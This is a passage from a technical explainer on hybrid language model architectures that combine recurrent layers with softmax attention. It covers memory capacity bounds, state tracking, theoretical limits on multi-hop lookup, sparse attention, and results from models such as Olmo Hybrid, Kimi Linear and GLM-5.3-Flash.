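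The transformer never learned the task, even though its cache kept every pair. Larson tried eleven configurations with three runs each, including models with up to 44.6 million parameters and three times as many training steps, and none did clearly better than chance. Because the cause is unknown, Larson rules out any conclusion about which design uses memory more efficiently. Transformers solve similar tasks almost perfectly in many other studies, so this training set-up probably caused the failure.

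The DeltaNet result is sound but is little evidence about capacity. Erasing the first of the model's two matrices destroyed recall, while erasing the second made almost no difference. The first matrix has 4,096 numbers, or 128 per pair, which is four times as many as Lindqvist and Orvieto's models needed. A model tested with 48 pairs stayed at chance, but it had only a quarter of the training, so this doesn't show a limit either.

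### Where the bit limit returns

Better training can't increase the number of bits a state can hold. The 340-million-parameter DeltaNet has a state of 2.6 million numbers across 20 layers. If each token took 32 numbers and no two layers stored the same content, the model could copy about 82,000 random tokens. A perfect storage method with 16 bits per number could hold about 2.8 million tokens. The model must lose some of a longer random text, however it was trained.

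The limit comes later for natural text, but a model can run short of useful memory long before the theoretical maximum. Sieberling and colleagues trained models of about 400 million parameters on texts of up to 64,000 tokens and tested them on books. Gated DeltaNet predicted the beginning of a book better than the transformer but fell behind after about 10,000 tokens. Between 16,000 and 64,000 tokens, its perplexity was 14.15, compared with 13.92 for the transformer.

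When Gated DeltaNet had a state eight times as large and the same training data, its perplexity over that range fell to 13.74, lower than the transformer's. This is evidence that state size matters in long texts, though predicting a book depends less on exact recall than finding a name or number does. Sieberling and colleagues argue that better update rules alone cannot lift the capacity limit and that the state has to grow. In their implementation, the larger state made training about 30 per cent slower.

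## Models that combine a growing cache with a fixed state

Most layers in a hybrid model are recurrent, and the rest use softmax attention. Its cache still grows with the text, but more slowly than a transformer's, because only the attention layers add to it. Several of the largest open models of 2026 use this design. In a closely matched comparison, a hybrid with 7 billion parameters needed about half as many training tokens as a transformer to reach the same score on MMLU. The main theoretical concern is that a model with fewer attention layers can make fewer lookups in a row before it answers.

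### Three recurrent layers to one attention layer

The most common pattern repeats three recurrent layers followed by one attention layer. At a million tokens and with eight key-value heads, each group of four layers takes about 4 GiB of memory, nearly all of it in the attention layer. Four attention layers would take 16 GiB. The hybrid's memory therefore grows at a quarter of the rate, but still in proportion to the length of the text.

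Kimi Linear, which introduced the KDA layer, has this pattern. It has 48 billion parameters and uses 3 billion of them for each token. Its attention layers use multi-head latent attention (MLA), which stores a compressed vector for each token and computes the keys and values from it. Zhang and colleagues trained a second model in the same way but with MLA in every layer. Kimi Linear scored higher than this second model on all the tasks they evaluated, used up to 75 per cent less cache, and generated up to six times as many tokens per second with a context of a million tokens.

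The 75 per cent reduction in cache size is expected, since three layers in four keep no cache. If generation time were spent only on reading the cache, a cache a quarter of the size would make generation about four times as fast. A smaller cache also leaves room to process more texts at once, which can raise total throughput further.

*What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (2026) describes Falcon-H1, which runs attention and a state space model side by side in the same block instead of placing them in separate layers.

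### Which part the model searches

The same paper tested whether a hybrid model retrieves information from its key-value cache or its recurrent state. After the model read a context, the experimenters saved both memories. They then kept one, reset the other, and had the model continue with the question. The paper concludes that the model can look up individual items in the cache but not in the recurrent state.

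*Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) found that the recurrent layers contribute to the lookup by building the query that softmax attention uses to search the cache. If a text says that Maya left her notebook in the kitchen and later asks where it is, the recurrent layers help turn the question into a query for the notebook's location, and an attention layer uses that query to retrieve "kitchen".

This is consistent with the earlier experiments in which recurrent layers recalled thousands of pairs, because those layers had no cache. In a hybrid, attention provides exact lookup from the start of training, so training probably puts little pressure on the recurrent layers to learn the same task.

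It also helps to explain why a few attention layers can improve performance so much. Waleffe and colleagues found that a small share of them closes much of the gap with transformers on recall tests, and Bick and colleagues closed half of a large gap on MMLU by restoring only two attention heads.

### Following a state that keeps changing

Some recurrent layers can also track a state through a long series of changes, which a transformer of fixed depth cannot do in general. Suppose a ball lies under the first of five cups, and a text lists hundreds of swaps, such as the first cup with the second, then the second with the fifth. To find the ball, a model has to apply the swaps in order, because the effect of each one depends on those before it. Tracking a variable that a program changes many times poses the same problem.

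A transformer processes all the tokens of a text in parallel, so its number of layers determines how many steps can build on one another. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal showed in 2023 that this confines transformers with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision to a restricted class of problems. If a standard but unproven assumption holds, following the cups through a text of any length is not in this class. A transformer can still solve the task if it writes down the ball's position after each swap.

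A Gated DeltaNet layer can follow the swaps in its state if it has the doubled erase strength that Merrill and colleagues use in Olmo Hybrid. Let the state be a row of five numbers with a 1 for the cup that holds the ball, so it starts as (1, 0, 0, 0, 0). The instruction to swap the first two cups produces the key (0.707, −0.707, 0, 0, 0) and writes no new value. Reading the state with this key gives 0.707. At full strength, the layer subtracts twice this number times the key:

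$$(1,0,0,0,0)-2\cdot0.707\cdot(0.707,-0.707,0,0,0)=(0,1,0,0,0)$$

The ball is now under the second cup. When two cups without the ball are swapped, the layer reads 0 and changes nothing. With the ordinary erase strength, the layer would subtract only half as much and end up with (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0, 0), which no longer shows where the ball is.

Kimi Linear and Qwen 3.5 keep the ordinary strength, as Merrill and colleagues point out, so this method is not open to every hybrid.

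Merrill and colleagues also proved that mixing recurrent and attention layers allows computations that neither can express alone, including some code evaluation problems. For instance, a program might define a long table, move a pointer many times and then read the entry it points to. Recurrent layers can track the pointer, and attention layers can look up the entry.

### Olmo Hybrid against Olmo 3

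Olmo Hybrid is a version of the transformer Olmo 3 with Gated DeltaNet in three of every four layers. Merrill and colleagues trained it on up to 6 trillion tokens and kept the other settings as close to Olmo 3's as they could. The two models have 7.0 and 6.8 billion parameters and trained at about the same speed.

In pretraining, the hybrid needed 49 per cent fewer tokens to reach the same MMLU accuracy and 35 per cent fewer to reach the same loss on web text. At the end of pretraining, it scored higher in mathematics (27.0 per cent against 23.3) and on multiple-choice questions, but lower in code (17.1 against 19.6) and slightly lower on general question answering. After a further stage of training on selected data, it led in all of these areas.

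The next table gives the RULER scores after both models had been adapted to longer texts.

| Model and method of extension | 4K tokens | 8K | 16K | 32K | 64K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, YaRN | 95.8 | 89.3 | 83.2 | 78.9 | 70.9 |
| Olmo Hybrid, YaRN | 92.8 | 91.3 | 90.0 | 84.7 | 76.9 |
| Olmo Hybrid, DroPE | 92.2 | 89.8 | 88.4 | 86.2 | 85.0 |

YaRN slows the rotations that encode position, while DroPE removes them. When both models use YaRN, the hybrid leads by 6 points at 64,000 tokens. Its lead with DroPE is 14 points, but that comparison changes both the architecture and the method, because the table has no DroPE result for Olmo 3, the transformer. Merrill and colleagues suspect that DroPE suits hybrids because recurrent layers process tokens in order and so carry information about position anyway. At 4,000 tokens, the transformer leads by 3 points.

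Olmo 3 and the hybrid both use full attention in a quarter of their layers. In the other layers, Olmo 3 uses a sliding window of 4,096 tokens, and the hybrid uses Gated DeltaNet. The experiment therefore shows that a recurrent state works better than a sliding window when combined with a few full attention layers. It does not show that a hybrid recalls more than a model with full attention in every layer.

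The comparison of RULER scores is also less controlled than the comparison of pretraining results. For the stage after pretraining, Merrill and colleagues filtered the data differently than for Olmo 3 7B, doubled the batch size and merged two separate runs.

Merrill and colleagues acknowledge that it is not obvious why the ability to solve particular formal problems should improve scores on MMLU. They propose that a more expressive architecture learns more from the same data, even on unrelated tasks. Smaller, fully controlled experiments confirmed that hybrids need fewer tokens. The theory is one of several possible reasons, and models with the ordinary erase strength have also done well.

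### Hybrids among the large models of 2026

The three-to-one pattern has spread to much larger models, though the attention layers differ.

| Model | Recurrent layers | Attention layers | Proportion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 | Gated DeltaNet | Softmax attention with an output gate | 3 to 1 |
| Kimi K3 | KDA | MLA with a gate, over the full text | 3 to 1, plus one attention layer |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Gated DeltaNet | Sparse attention | 3 to 1 |
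| GLM-5.3-Flash | KDA | MLA with sparse attention | 34 to 11 |

Kimi K3, released in July 2026, is the largest of these. The developer's announcement, Kimi (2026), lists 2.8 trillion parameters and a context window of a million tokens, and the technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), lists 104 billion parameters used for each token. According to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3*, the model has 24 full-attention layers, one at every fourth layer up to layer 92 and one at layer 93. As in Olmo Hybrid after DroPE, these layers have no position encoding.

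In Kimi's own tests, K3 trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol but outperformed the other models tested. A hybrid can therefore come close to the strongest models of its time, but K3 differs from its predecessor in too many ways to attribute its results to the recurrent layers.

Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3-Flash, states in *GLM-5.3-Flash* that the model combines sparse and linear attention and uses 18 billion of its 320 billion parameters per token. Raschka gives the layer counts in *GLM-5.3-Flash Architecture Notes* and calls the model a "super hybrid" because both of its layer types save computation.

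Tan and colleagues collected 59 model releases up to September 2026 and found that hybrids were becoming more common but that developers had not converged on one design. Among the 11 strong open models they compared, direct retrieval of individual tokens was still important.

MiniMax, another Chinese developer, adopted hybrids and later abandoned them. The journalist 李娜 (Li Na, 2026) traces these decisions in *Kimi 和 DeepSeek，为什么出现在同一张模型架构图里？*. An early model with only linear attention nearly matched a transformer at 15 billion parameters, but larger ones had trouble retrieving details from long texts. MiniMax therefore added one softmax layer for every seven linear ones. It ran about 3,700 pretraining experiments before training the 456-billion-parameter MiniMax-01, released in January 2025.

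As the models grew, the hybrid fell behind full attention at multi-hop reasoning, in which each step needs the result of the one before. The benchmarks used for MiniMax-01 had not shown this. Small hybrids caught up after MiniMax changed its tests and training, but the company worried about other weaknesses it had not found and returned to full attention with its M2 model.

Hybrids also complicate the reuse of stored prompts. Many requests to a server begin with the same text, such as a long instruction or the earlier part of a conversation. The cache entries for that text do not depend on what follows, so the server can keep them and discard the entries after the point where two prompts diverge. A recurrent state can't be truncated this way because it summarises everything up to one position. To resume from a given position, the server needs a copy of the state saved at that position.

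Kimi charges $0.30 per million input tokens when it can reuse stored work and $3.00 when it can't, and reports a reuse rate above 90 per cent for coding. The software project vLLM (2026) had to change its core code to support K3. It can now reuse part of a prompt without saving the recurrent state at every small block of tokens.

### Why a chain of lookups needs several attention layers

MiniMax's difficulty with multi-hop reasoning has a counterpart in theory. Take a text that first lists where some men were born, then lists whose father each man is, and finally asks for the birthplace of Ana's father:

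Karim Lyon, Paul Oslo; Ana Karim, Ben Paul; Ana

The answer is Lyon. Each list is a function that maps one name to another, and the task is to apply one function to the result of the other, which is called function composition. With two attention layers, the first can map Ana to Karim and the second can map Karim to Lyon.

One attention layer is enough for a single lookup. In *Limitations and Comparisons of Attention Mechanisms*, Ye (2026) gives each item a binary code and builds its key from the code followed by the same code with zeros and ones exchanged. The code (1, 0, 1) gives the key (1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0). The dot product of two such vectors is the number of bits on which the codes agree, so the right key always scores at least 1 higher than any other. Multiplying the scores by the square of the logarithm of the text's length makes this gap large enough to overcome dilution.

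If a hybrid has only one attention layer, the second lookup has to use a recurrent state, which must then hold one of the lists. The state would not need to hold a list if Ana's name came first, followed by the fathers and then the birthplaces, because a recurrent layer could carry a single name and replace it at each matching entry.

Ye, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention*, analysed chains of *L* functions. In their version, each function after the first also takes an extra argument:

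$$i_1=z_1(z_0),\qquad i_{\ell+1}=z_{\ell+1}(w_\ell,\,i_\ell)$$

Here $z_0$ is the starting item and $z_1,\dots,z_L$ are the functions, which the text lists in reverse order. The extra arguments $w_\ell$ appear only in the last token, so the model cannot combine the lists at earlier tokens without preparing for every possible argument.

Chen, Peng and Wu proved in 2025 that *L* + 1 layers of full attention can solve this task with a size that grows only as a power of the logarithm of the text's length. Ye and colleagues later proved that a small model cannot solve it with *L* − 1 full attention layers, even if $2^{3L^2}$ linear attention layers follow each of them. For *L* = 2, a small model can solve the task with three full attention layers, but not with one followed by 4,096 linear attention layers. The result covers all recurrent layers, including Mamba and Gated DeltaNet.

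The proof treats the model as a group of players who each hold one function and exchange messages. In an attention layer, a player can get an answer that depends on what that player already knows. In a linear layer, each player can only pass a fixed-length message to the next, and must write it before knowing what later players need.

The theorem limits the number of attention layers. A hybrid with *L* + 1 of them can still solve the task, because its recurrent layers can pass their input on unchanged. Chen, Peng and Wu proved that a transformer with exactly *L* layers also fails. A hybrid has less lookup depth than a transformer with the same total number of layers.

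The bound is also far from the scale of real models. It applies when the number of heads times their length times the bits per number is at most $n^{2^{-4L-2}}$, where *n* is the length of the prompt. For *L* = 2, this limit is the 1,024th root of *n*, or about 1.01 for a million tokens. For a layer with 32 heads of 128 numbers at 16 bits, the product is 65,536. The theorem shows that linear layers can't replace attention layers in the limit, but it can't explain what MiniMax observed.

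Both results concern answers that a model gives in a single pass. A model that can write out intermediate steps can first write "Karim" and then look up Karim with the same attention layer. Ye and colleagues cite a proof that a small one-layer transformer can solve the whole chain this way. Written steps do not solve the problem for a purely recurrent model, because its state may already have lost the lists. Ye's slides cite work by Wen, Dang and Lyu showing that adding one attention layer removes this obstacle and lets the combined model, with written reasoning, carry out any computation that takes a polynomial number of steps.

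### Several hops through one cache

In *Improving the Expressive Power of Hybrid Sequence Models via Multi-Hop Retrieval*, Eitan, Yehudai and Maron (2026) looked for a way to make several lookups with one attention layer. They first examined a single hybrid block, which has one attention layer with any number of recurrent layers before and after it. To compose two functions on *n* items, the block's size must grow at least as fast as √*n*, where size is the width times the bits per number times the number of layers after the attention layer, plus a constant.

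Some recent designs, such as HySparse, let the later layers read the few cache entries that scored highest in the attention layer. Eitan and colleagues proved that the same √*n* limit applies. In the example, the final "Ana" scores highly with the entry "Ana Karim", but nothing makes it score highly with "Karim Lyon", so that entry may never reach the later layers.

Their remedy, multi-hop retrieval attention (MuRA), also follows the links of the entries it finds. When the model read "Ana Karim", that entry could itself attend to the earlier "Karim Lyon". MuRA works as follows:

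1. The attention layer computes its scores once, and each token selects the earlier tokens with the highest scores.
2. For each token reached in this way, the method adds the tokens that it had selected in turn. It repeats this for a fixed number of hops.
3. The later layers form new queries and search only this set of candidates, using the original keys and values.

From "Ana", the first hop reaches the entry with Karim, and the second reaches the one with Lyon. The block needs no further cache, and for a fixed number of hops and selections, each later layer does a constant amount of work per token. But the set of reachable entries grows quickly with the number of hops. With four selections per token, three hops can reach up to 84 entries. This route also depends on the order of the text, since the entry for Ana could not have attended to a birthplace that came later.

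Eitan and colleagues proved that one block with *m* hops can compose *m* functions with constant width and depth. To compose *m* + 1 functions, the block's size must grow at least as fast as $n^{1/(m+1)}$, even if it retrieves the same total number of entries. Trained models with one to four hops were nearly perfect on chains of functions no longer than their number of hops, and struggled with longer ones. The existing hybrids they tested struggled with chains of more than one function.

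These hybrids failed at sizes where the theorem does not rule out success. With vectors of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits, the √*n* bound would, up to a constant factor, limit the model only for lists of at least about 4 billion items. Training therefore seems to have trouble finding a solution well before the models run out of capacity, as it did with recall. All the experiments used synthetic tasks, so they don't show whether MuRA improves language models.

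### Reading only part of the cache

Even a few full attention layers require a lot of computation in very long texts, because each new token has to be compared with all earlier ones. Sparse attention reduces computation and data transfer by attending to only a selected part of the cache, though the model still has to store every entry. It can also reduce dilution, as it did when Gollapudi and colleagues limited their model's later layers to the best-scoring documents.

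In GLM-5.3-Flash, a small component called an indexer compares a short query with a short key for every token and picks the tokens that the attention layer will read. At a million tokens, the indexer becomes the slowest part. According to the hosting company Featherless, Z.ai therefore compresses every four index keys into one. Z.ai reports that GLM-5.3-Flash needs a third of the attention computation of GLM-5.3 and a cache less than a quarter as large.

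The Qwen3.8 model in the table also replaced its remaining full attention with a sparse version. MiniMax made a similar change in June 2026, without returning to recurrent layers. Its M3 model first selects the relevant parts of the text. The company says that with a context of a million tokens, M3 uses about a twentieth as much computation per token as the previous generation. Li attributes the change to AI agents, whose record of searches, code and error messages keeps growing as they work.

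The selection may miss the entry the model needs. Ye and colleagues proved a limit for designs that divide the text into blocks of *B* tokens, compress each block into a summary and use the summaries to choose which blocks to read in full. In their task, the model receives a list of numbers and must decide, for each one, whether it and an earlier number add up to a multiple of *M*. If *M* is 10 and the list contains a 3, the answer at a later 7 is yes. Full attention can solve this using one layer and one head, with vectors of three numbers. With sparse attention, the size of a single layer has to grow in proportion to *B* log *n*, because the summaries must contain enough information to determine which numbers are in each block.

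For blocks of 64 tokens in a text of a million, *B* log *n* is about 1,300 bits, which a normal layer far exceeds. As with the other bounds, performance in practice depends on whether training produces summaries or index keys that preserve the right details. The indexer has to predict from a short key whether a token will matter, which is harder when a question is worded differently from the text.

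### Exact stores beside a recurrent state

A recurrent model can also keep a separate exact memory without any full attention layers. Cui (2026), in *A Hippocampus for Linear Attention*, added one to a Gated DeltaNet model to hold information that the recurrent state would forget. In a model with 340 million parameters trained on 15 billion tokens, this lowered perplexity on WikiText from 27.32 to 22.92, compared with 26.88 for a transformer. The improvement on LAMBADA was much smaller, from 30.95 to 30.26.

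The choice of what to store affected retrieval. Cui compared the method, called HOLA, with a version whose exact memory, matched in size, held the most recent tokens. HOLA found a hidden sentence much more reliably in texts of up to 32,000 tokens, 16 times its training length.

NoteBank goes further and archives the text itself outside the state. It raised the accuracy of Gated DeltaNet on six retrieval tasks at a million tokens from 1.7 to 70.3 per cent. The low initial accuracy shows that the state had kept little of the text in a form the model could retrieve.

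An archive's memory also grows in proportion to the text, as the counting bound requires for arbitrary content, but plain text is far more compact than keys and values. At two bytes per token, a million tokens take 2 megabytes, compared with about 4 GiB for the cache of a single attention layer. However, stored text has no keys or values, so a model has to process a passage again before using its contents.
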